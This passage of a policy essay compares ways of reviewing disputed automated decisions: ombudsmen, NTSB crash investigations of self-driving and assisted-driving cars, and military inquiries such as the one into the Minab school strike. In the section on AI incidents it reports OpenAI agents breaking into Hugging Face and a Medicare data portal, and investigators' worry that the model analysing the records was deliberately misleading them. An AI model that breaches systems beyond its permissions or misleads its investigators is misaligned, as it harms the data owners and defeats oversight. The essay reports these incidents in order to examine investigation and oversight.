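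The pattern is similar in Britain. Credit Connect's *Financial services complaints rise to 1.87m* (2026) reports that financial firms received about 3.7 million complaints in 2025 and upheld more than half of them. The Financial Ombudsman Service gets roughly one new case for every 17 of those complaints. The share it upholds can also change with the mix of cases, even if no firm behaves differently. In one recent quarter it upheld 27% of complaints, or 31% excluding a batch of motor finance cases that it had rejected together.

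The Oversight Board's 90% figure is even harder to interpret, because the Board picks its cases and every summary decision concerns a post on which Meta has already reversed itself. As with the aged-care tool, only an independent check of a sample of decisions, including ones nobody disputed, would show how often any of these systems is wrong.

### Whether industry-funded boards lend companies credit

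Critics worry that a company can use a board to look accountable without changing its system. This worry has some historical basis. Beqiraj, Garahan and Shuttleworth (2018), in *Ombudsman schemes and effective access to justice*, found that industries had set up ombudsman schemes to boost consumer confidence, and warned that some bodies called ombudsmen may lack independence.

Companies cite these schemes in their own defence. Axios' *ACA insurers deny 20% of claims* (2025) quotes the insurers' trade body, AHIP, as saying that an appeal "is always available", with internal and external review. In Turner's report, Meta calls its Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" and says that regulators around the world are increasingly looking to it.

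The usual reply to concerns about company funding is that paying for a board is different from controlling it. A British bank cannot refuse the levy, choose its ombudsman or leave the scheme, and the FCA appoints the service's directors. American insurers must not reward review organisations for upholding denials, and must assign cases at random or in rotation. Meta has put its money for the Oversight Board into a trust. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from that trust, but the Irish regulator certified it, and Meta's competitors must also deal with it.

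The high reversal rates that boards quote are weak evidence of independence, for the reasons already given. The Oversight Board's decision to rule on the breast cancer post after Meta had asked it not to is better evidence, as is its public admission of frustrations with the company, which Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reported in December 2025.

A statutory scheme can instead come under pressure from legislation. The British bill from May 2026 would require the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had met the relevant FCA rules as the regulator intended them. Firms would gain certainty, while a customer treated unfairly by a lawful but badly designed scoring system could lose their best argument.

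The critics' stronger point is that very few denials reach external review, which would be a problem even if every reviewer were entirely independent. If the marketplace insurers had lost all 5,881 external reviews that KFF counted for 2024, they would have had to pay about 0.007% of the claims they denied.

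## Accident investigators for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems

Nobody can reverse a self-driving car's decision not to brake after it hits someone, whereas a tribunal can restore a benefit and a dispute board can get a blocked account reopened. Supporters of accident investigation argue that the most urgent task is to find out why the crash happened, because thousands of other cars may be running the same software. Like supporters of ombudsmen, they also expect people to speak more openly to someone who isn't deciding who should pay or go to prison. Such an inquiry is called a no-blame investigation. The best-known body that works this way is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation, shipping, railway and pipeline accidents, and selected road accidents.

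### How the NTSB investigates

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress did so because transport regulators may themselves become part of an investigation. The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them.

According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the agency normally sends people to the scene once it decides to investigate an accident. They examine the wreckage, secure any recorders, collect maintenance records and interview witnesses. The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony, and sometimes holds a public hearing where witnesses testify under oath.

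The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and cannot keep an expert on every manufacturer's software, so it makes outside organisations, usually including the manufacturer, "parties" to an investigation. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, a party reports to the NTSB, must contribute technical expertise and cannot send lawyers. Parties check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose a cause and recommendations, but they do not take part in the analysis or write the final report. The factual reports and the parties' proposals go into a public docket, so anyone can compare a manufacturer's proposed conclusions with the NTSB's own.

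The final report states a "probable cause", which the members usually adopt by vote in major cases. The agency aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. It then sends safety recommendations to regulators, companies and others, but cannot order anyone to follow them.

Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The agency's rules apply this bar to the report containing its analysis and probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer therefore cannot tell a jury that the NTSB faulted the software, but can usually rely on the speeds and braking times that investigators recorded. An engineer's frank answer may also end up in a docket that opposing lawyers will read, so the protection is narrower than the phrase "no blame" suggests.

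### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Uber became a party to the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software had done.

The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system recognised the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but to avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response. Uber had also disabled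 the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

An in-car camera showed the safety operator repeatedly looking down, and streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. In November 2019 the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lack of oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

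Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Because the criminal case was about whether she was watching the road, there was little need to examine the one-second pause, even though another company could have been making a similar design choice at the same time.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

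A more recent investigation shows how much an investigator still depends on the manufacturer. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es. In San Antonio, Texas, one hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone and killed both cars' drivers. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed without the driver's hands on the wheel but requires the driver to watch the road. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked.

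The NTSB learned of the San Antonio crash 19 days after it happened, so it took much of its evidence from the car's electronics and police body cameras.

| Evidence from San Antonio | What the NTSB obtained |
|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Speed, and confirmation that emergency braking was switched on but did not activate |
| Driver-monitoring module | Five seconds of eye movements before the crash and one photograph of the driver, which Ford had to retrieve and decrypt |
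| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash, for reasons the NTSB could not establish |
| Data the car sent to Ford | One set that ended five and a half minutes before the crash, and a more limited one that ended six seconds before |
| Records for the driver's second phone | Nothing, because Google had not supplied data despite several subpoenas |
| The driver's account | A police interview on video and Ford's notes of a conversation with him |

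In the last five seconds, the driver looked mostly at the screen showing his route, and at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still rated him attentive throughout, because a brief glance forward reset its timer. Ford also told the NTSB that it had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, to prevent sudden braking for bridges and road signs. Ford did not specifically state this limit in the owner's manual.

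The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, and that the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. In the Philadelphia crash, it found that the Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone, and that Ford contributed by allowing BlueCruise to run at excessive speed in a work zone. Its six new recommendations included better driver monitoring, limits on speeding in BlueCruise, and a federal requirement to record what such systems do.

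The evidence on whether people speak more freely is mixed. Ford's engineers explained a design choice that a defendant's lawyers might have fought to keep out of a public document. But the San Antonio driver, who had talked to the police and Ford, refused through his lawyer to talk to the NTSB. His caution is understandable, because the NTSB does not investigate crimes but cannot promise that nobody else will, and a finding that "the driver's failure to respond" caused a crash sounds a lot like blaming the driver.

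Investigators needed Ford's help even to establish that BlueCruise was on, so Ford also had considerable influence over what anyone could know. *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation by the Arnolt Center, raises a similar concern about the NTSB's reliance on outside help in aviation. Keeping parties out of the analysis reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a manufacturer that controls the only means of reading a recorder could withhold information the NTSB does not know to ask for.

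### A driverless car and a school bus

Investigators can also learn from events in which nobody is hurt. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after reports that its cars were illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus again on 12 January 2026.

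According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car at first stopped correctly. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The software update was therefore at most part of the solution, because in this case a person gave the wrong answer. A review body that classed this as a purely automated decision would have looked for the error in the software instead of the worker's answer.

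The bus carried its own cameras, so Waymo may not have held the only recording. Waymo and the school district are parties to the investigation, and as of March the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

### What Cruise left out

When Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, reported a crash in San Francisco, regulators at first had no such independent source. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet.

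Cruise had the video when it met regulators the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired to examine its conduct found that staff had planned to play the whole video rather than describe what it showed. Connection problems disrupted the playback, and nobody mentioned the dragging to the officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the rest from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

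Cruise also omitted the dragging from written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a US$1.5 million penalty. It separately agreed to pay a US$500,000 fine to avoid prosecution, and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The omission mattered because the first collision and the dragging had different causes. An official who saw only the first might reasonably have concluded that the other driver was responsible and that the taxi could have done little about it. An investigator with the power to take the car and its data would not have had to rely on a video call, though the Ford case suggests that having a recorder helps only if someone can read it. A no-blame body also could not have fined Cruise, so it would have needed a regulator or prosecutor to punish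 lying.

### Britain's vehicle inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of harm from authorised automated vehicles on the road. Under the Act, it is "no part of that purpose to establish blame or liability" for a particular incident. The inspectors can make safety recommendations, while a separate part of the Act lets regulators penalise companies responsible for self-driving systems.

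The published text of the Act still marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as not in force. In December 2025 the government called for evidence on how to carry out the Act, and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* includes a chapter on investigating incidents. The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). The government then consulted until 9 September on the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft of the safety principles it will use to decide which vehicles to authorise. It has said it wants the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

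Even then, the inspectors may not cover some of the systems already involved in fatal crashes. A car whose driver must constantly watch the road cannot be authorised as self-driving, so a British crash like the one in San Antonio would probably fall outside their main purpose.

### Extending the model to AI incidents

Some researchers want similar investigations when AI systems cause harm outside transport. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2026 that AI companies log incidents in which their systems misbehave and look for the root causes of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that outside researchers would ideally carry out these investigations or at least review them.

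The comparison with transport is good in some respects. Like Ford, an AI company holds most of the evidence and may be the only organisation that can interpret it. The same model may also be running in thousands of places, so a good explanation of one failure could prevent many similar ones.

A car crash is hard to miss, but a company may be the only one to know that its AI system has done something wrong. An investigator who waits for companies to report incidents is therefore of little use if they can choose not to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The federal government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

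Australia responded on 10 November by announcing plans for an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. The penalties would encourage reporting, but the regulator would be enforcing rules rather than conducting no-blame investigations. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. Engineers facing that possibility would have good reason to say as little as the San Antonio driver did. Australia could reduce this problem by having a separate body investigate causes, with legal limits on how prosecutors could use what people told it.

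Reviews may also not be published in full. The government released 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the breach but not the full report, and the prime minister cited national security as the reason. A public docket lets other companies learn from an accident, but they have little way to check whether the diagnosis was right if they see only the recommendations.

The accident investigation model also fits poorly with many disputed decisions about individuals. An investigator could easily have found the averaging error in Robodebt, but there was no single event comparable to a crash to prompt an investigation. Instead, a large number of people each received a letter that confused them. An ombudsman's own-motion investigation is probably a better model for that kind of harm.

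### Investigators whom the company invites

The closest AI has come to an accident investigation was an inquiry held at the developer's invitation. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry.

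| | NTSB on the Ford crashes | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request; OpenAI set the dates covered |
| Evidence | Can subpoena; took modules from the cars but needed Ford to read them | Could request data and interviews; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Time | About two years | Six days on site; four weeks from agreement to publication |
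| Money | Public funds | No fee, but about US$400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | The NTSB decides; factual reports go into a public docket | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

OpenAI gave more access than these terms required. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them much fuller records after they pointed out gaps. They spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR also published the main limits on its access, and stated that the report disclosed anything else OpenAI had removed that was important to METR's conclusions.

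Still, the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat, all of which a statutory investigator would probably have considered central. The NTSB could not have found Ford's driver monitoring inadequate if Ford had been able to exclude it from the investigation.

METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and had worried that its conduct might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB also needs a manufacturer's help, but it can investigate a crash without the manufacturer's invitation.

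The investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records, because there were too many to read by hand. That model was one of those under investigation, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. A public investigator would face the same volume of material and would need another way to analyze it.

A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, imposed by law if companies would not agree. That would fix the problems of scope and publication, but invited inquiries are faster. METR's findings came out about six weeks after the attack ended, when the lessons were still useful to other companies. An agency that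 takes two years might be describing models that are no longer in use.

### An explanation but no remedy

The main objection to accident investigation is that it gives injured people an explanation but no compensation and no ruling on who was responsible. Another body has to provide those, and the investigation can slow its work.

Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains that families' lawyers cannot join an NTSB investigation, even though the manufacturer's engineers can. In a 1986 case, claimants argued that taking an engine apart would spoil evidence they needed. The court upheld their exclusion because the NTSB's job was to find the probable cause, not to settle civil liability. Families normally cannot get the wreckage or recorder data until the agency has finished.

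Texas and Pennsylvania generally give relatives two years to sue over a death. The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes is dated 31 March 2026, about five weeks after that period ended for the San Antonio crash and four weeks after it ended for the Philadelphia crash. A family that waited for the report before deciding whether to sue Ford could have lost the right to do so.

One answer is to let investigators and claimants work at the same time and give both sides an early, supervised copy of the data. This would keep explaining a crash separate from assigning liability, and the manufacturer would no longer be the only party to the dispute that has seen the evidence. But it might also make companies more guarded with investigators, a risk that defenders of the present rule do not want to take.

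Criminal courts also work separately. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was still awaiting a trial date. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks of her death, some 20 months before the NTSB published its findings on the software.

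## Disputed military decisions: inquiry by the command or by outsiders

When an airstrike kills civilians, the force that carried it out usually holds nearly all the evidence about the decision, and it can classify that evidence. The site may also lie in enemy territory, where it is hard to examine. Armed forces therefore investigate most disputed strikes themselves, through an officer whom a commander or the defence ministry appoints. Human rights groups, bereaved families and some legislators want someone outside the armed forces to investigate instead, or at least to check the result.

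The disagreement is older than AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Targeting software gives investigators more to examine, because an officer may now approve a target based on an unchecked ranking or map record.

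### The case for the command

Supporters of command inquiries argue that a strike can't be judged from the damage alone, because under the law of war its legality depends on what the planners knew, or could feasibly have found out, before they attacked. The evidence for this is in target files, drone video, message logs and legal advice, all of which an investigating officer can obtain. An officer who has planned strikes will also know whether an hour of surveillance was unusually short for that kind of target.

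A commander can act on the findings of an internal inquiry the same day, by withdrawing a faulty target list before the next wave of attacks or by removing an officer from duty. The armed forces can also refer a case for court martial. Keeping the inquiry inside the military avoids revealing to the enemy which satellites or informants supplied the intelligence.

Inquiry by the command worked fairly well after the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. An American gunship killed 42 people at the hospital, which the charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran. US Central Command published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 people. The report included findings that the charity could not have worked out from the ruins. The crew's coordinates had led to an open field, and they had then picked out a large building nearby that roughly matched the description of their target.

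### The case for outsiders

After the same inquiry, Central Command concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. No one faced criminal charges, and Médecins Sans Frontières refused to accept the military as judge of its own conduct.

The command may also misread the evidence it has. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The country's most senior general called the strike "righteous" a few days later. The military had its own video, but it acknowledged the mistake only after journalists visited the family's home and traced the driver's movements that day. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Colleagues of the people who made those assumptions may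 well share them.

Critics add that victims' families cannot respond to unpublished findings or use them to support a claim. Amnesty International has called for the US inquiry into the Minab school strike to be transparent and for the government to publish its findings.

Outside investigators can often prove what a missile hit but not why someone aimed it there.

### The duty to investigate

International law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes, but mostly does not specify who must conduct the investigation. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, states must search for people suspected of the most serious violations and bring them to trial. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its study of the customary rules that bind all states, lists a wider duty to investigate suspected war crimes by a state's own forces and to prosecute where appropriate. An inquiry by the command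 can help meet that duty.

Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Conventions, created the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an outside body of 15 experts. It can investigate an alleged serious violation only if both states have accepted its authority in advance or agree to it for that case. Even then, it keeps its findings confidential unless all the parties ask it to publish them. The Commission offered its services after the Kunduz hospital attack, but the American and Afghan governments did not consent. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, so the Commission would need both governments' agreement to investigate Minab.

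#### *Hanan v. Germany*

European human rights law goes further, though it does not bind the United States. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz. The bombs killed dozens of people, including Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 12 and 8. German federal prosecutors closed their case in April 2010. They accepted that Klein had believed an informant who repeatedly told him only insurgents were present.

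Hanan argued that this investigation was inadequate. In February 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany owed him an effective investigation, partly because customary law required it to investigate and the Afghan authorities had no legal power to prosecute German soldiers. To be effective, an investigation must be independent, prompt and capable of establishing whether the force was lawful and who was responsible. It must also be open enough for the public to scrutinize it and for relatives to protect their interests. The court applies these requirements realistically in a war zone. It ruled unanimously that Germany had met them, even though Klein's own command had made the first inquiries at the site. It also took into account that a parliamentary inquiry had examined the strike in public.

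*Hanan* therefore allows investigators to rely heavily on military evidence, provided that someone sufficiently independent decides the case. The ruling would be harder to apply to a target that software had recommended. Prosecutors could settle Klein's criminal liability by establishing what he believed. An officer who trusted a system might believe just as sincerely that a target was military, but a prosecutor who examined only that belief would not find out whether the system was reliable enough to trust.

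#### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act excludes any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a contractor. A European army can therefore run targeting software without the record-keeping duties that will apply to a benefits agency's eligibility checks. Lawmakers reasoned that defence is mainly a matter for national governments and that international law is better suited to regulating it. If a police force later uses the same software, the Act applies to that use.

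### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The town's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

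The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. But it had been walled off and turned into a school by 2016, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Recent satellite images showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields.

#### The Pentagon's inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran. A preliminary military inquiry then found that American forces were probably responsible. In March, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reported that the inquiry blamed outdated target coding and that officials thought an AI error unlikely.

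The Pentagon moved the investigation to a higher level that month. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes this second inquiry as independent and says investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. According to Shalev, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump cited an investigation when he said "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school.

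Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg story that the report had been almost finished for months. Advisers to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had reportedly told staff that it would not be published before 3 November, the day of the midterm elections. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

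The investigators may well have been independent of the officers who planned the strike, but Hegseth's office controls publication. By late November, the wait for their findings was already about two months longer than the wait for the Kunduz hospital report.

#### What officials told reporters

Most public knowledge of the findings comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that they listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Headlines saying that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike overstate this, because overreliance on AI was only one of the causes listed. The AI was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify possible targets.

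Summaries of the Bloomberg story also differ on what American personnel knew within hours of the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says that they knew the target was a school. A French account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, says that some knew the United States was responsible. If the French version is right, some officials already knew this when the president was blaming Iran.

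Maven's involvement alone proves little, because it supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). An investigator would need to know what the software did with this target. It might have presented an old record as current, or offered newer images that nobody opened.

Maven could also have contributed by speeding up the whole campaign. O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners presumably prepared many of them in advance and worked on several at once, so the 86-second average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is military.

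The staff cuts are the hardest part for the Pentagon to judge fairly, because any inquiry that took them seriously would have to criticise a decision made under Hegseth, whose office decides when to release the report. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping civilians' presence before an attack. It also fired inspectors general, who investigate departments from within.

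#### Palantir's reply

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be true, and it fits what officials thought in March, but the public cannot check it while the inquiry remains secret. The lack of a published report does not support the company's claim either. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes.

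#### The UN mission's findings

The fullest published inquiry comes from outside the command. The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's crackdown on protests, and the mission later examined the war too. In its report, published on 17 September, its three members said they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. They reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the day of the Minab attack. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

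UN investigators generally take "reasonable grounds" to mean that the evidence would satisfy an ordinarily prudent observer that something happened. This standard is enough to justify a criminal investigation but well short of the proof needed to convict.

YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission interviewed 73 people for its full report, which also covers Iran's treatment of protesters. The mission also used satellite images, video, photographs, weapons analysis and official Iranian statements. It counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and concluded that the school building was itself an intended point of impact. One weapon hit the lower floor and a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike.

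The mission had no comparable evidence from the American side. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. This lack of evidence matters most for its finding about the Americans' state of mind. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the United States acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly. He also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school. That description is right about the building, but the mission did not find that anyone knew it was full of children and wanted to kill them.

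Recklessness normally means a person was aware of a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. The satellite images are good evidence that a careful planner would have recognised a school. They are weaker evidence of what the actual planners were aware of, particularly if the planners saw only a database entry that labelled the building as military. The mission's best answer is that an armed force that bombs from old records must know some of them will be wrong. The Pentagon has the target file and message logs, which would do much to settle the question.

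The accounts of the intelligence differ too. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the mission found that the Americans relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site without properly verifying it. Officials who spoke to reporters emphasised an old record of the building. Both accounts could be true, but an unreliable tip about a commander would call for different reforms from a database that nobody had updated for a decade.

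The mission's findings are not legally binding. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The administration regards the Human Rights Council as biased and has withdrawn from it. The charge of bias is less persuasive against this mission, which accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same report.

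| Question | What the evidence supports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whose weapon hit the school? | An American Tomahawk, according to weapons specialists; Cooper's statement in May supports this | Established, though the administration has not directly accepted responsibility |
| Was the school building the aim point? | Yes, according to the UN mission and accounts of the first US inquiry | Well supported |
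| How many missiles hit the school? | Two, according to the UN mission; Just Security counted three on the compound | Unsettled |
| Why was the building on a target list? | Old intelligence that nobody had corrected | Reported by unnamed officials; no published document |
| Did reliance on Maven contribute? | Officials said so in September but thought an AI error unlikely in March; Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault | Disputed |
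| Was the failure reckless or merely careless? | The UN mission found recklessness without seeing American records | Disputed |

After American politicians called the strike a mistake, Lawfare pointed out that errors in choosing a target do not excuse a force that failed to take the precautions the law requires.

#### What Congress can do

Congress may have the best chance of any outside body of seeing the Pentagon's report. Its committees can subpoena documents and withhold money, but only by majority vote, so the lawmakers who demanded the report in July could not order its release. Republicans suffered defeats in the midterms, and if Democrats chair the relevant committees from January 2027, a subpoena will be much more likely. A committee might still read the report in private and publish nothing.

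Hudson instead wants a standing rule that would require the military, after grave civilian harm, to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A pause would put some pressure on the command to finish quickly, which nothing in the present system does. Military leaders would probably object that an enemy could exploit the pause, and the rule would need a narrow definition of what has to stop.

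### The Dutch commission on Hawija

An outside inquiry can lack essential evidence even when its own government cooperates. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside caused a far larger blast than the planners had expected, wrecking the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament that month that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch attacks. The Dutch public learned who had dropped the bombs only in 2019, from journalists.

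The government then appointed a commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. The commission reported in January 2025, more than nine years after the attack. It concluded that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American intelligence and had not asked enough about the people living near the factory. It also found that ministers had given parliament wrong or incomplete information.

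A Dutch commission had no power to compel the United States, which had supplied the intelligence for the attack. It could establish what the Dutch had been told and what they had failed to ask, but it was much less able to find out why the American assessment was wrong. Its access to Dutch evidence was also incomplete. Weeks after the commission reported, the defence ministry found video of the attack that it had previously been unable to produce.

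The commission was still worth having, because the ministry had little incentive to find that it had misled parliament. But the commission's experience suggests that coalition partners need to agree on sharing evidence with outside inquiries before an operation starts. The same problem would arise if a country joined a campaign that relied on an ally's targeting software. Its investigators could question its pilots and lawyers but might never see how the software had selected the target.

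### The HALO Act

A US Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), would ensure that some of the necessary records exist. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or attack targets. The defense secretary would have to name a commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. Each system would have to keep records of its target data, "decision logic" and operators' actions in enough detail for someone to review an attack afterwards.

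The reviewers would mostly work for the Pentagon. The bill requires systems to be open to audit by "relevant personnel of the Department" with the right security clearance. It also requires the secretary to set up procedures for investigating misuse. The Pentagon's testing director would keep a central file of failures and unintended behaviour.

Only Congress has a regular outside role. Every six months the secretary would have to send six congressional committees reports on significant uses of AI in operations, including a detailed account of any incident that killed or injured civilians. The secretary would also have to review weapon systems already in use and attest whether each one complies. These duties would improve on the current situation, in which Congress has had to ask for the Minab findings. But the secretary would write the reports, and the bill gives the committees no new right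 to inspect the records behind them. It does not require the secretary to publish the reports, and it gives victims no part in the process.

#### Whether the bill would cover Maven

It is doubtful that the record-keeping duty would apply to the system at issue in Minab. The bill exempts systems that are not weapon systems, and Maven is a software platform that does not fire weapons. The bill also exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that American forces also used Maven to prioritize targets and help choose munitions. Those uses would take Maven outside the second exemption, but a Pentagon lawyer could still rely on the first.

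The exemptions do not apply to the reports to Congress, which cover any AI the department uses. After another strike like the one on Minab, the secretary might have to explain to Congress what went wrong with a system even though the bill did not require the records needed to find out to be kept. Removing the exemption for identification systems and stating that the bill covers targeting software would fix this. Another clause could give an inspector general or a congressional investigator access to the records after any attack that kills civilians.

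The rule on non-compliant systems is also muddled. The secretary must "immediately cease all use" of a system found not to comply, but must also send Congress any national security justification for continuing to use it. A department that wanted to keep using a system would probably emphasise the second provision.

### Redress for harm from military AI

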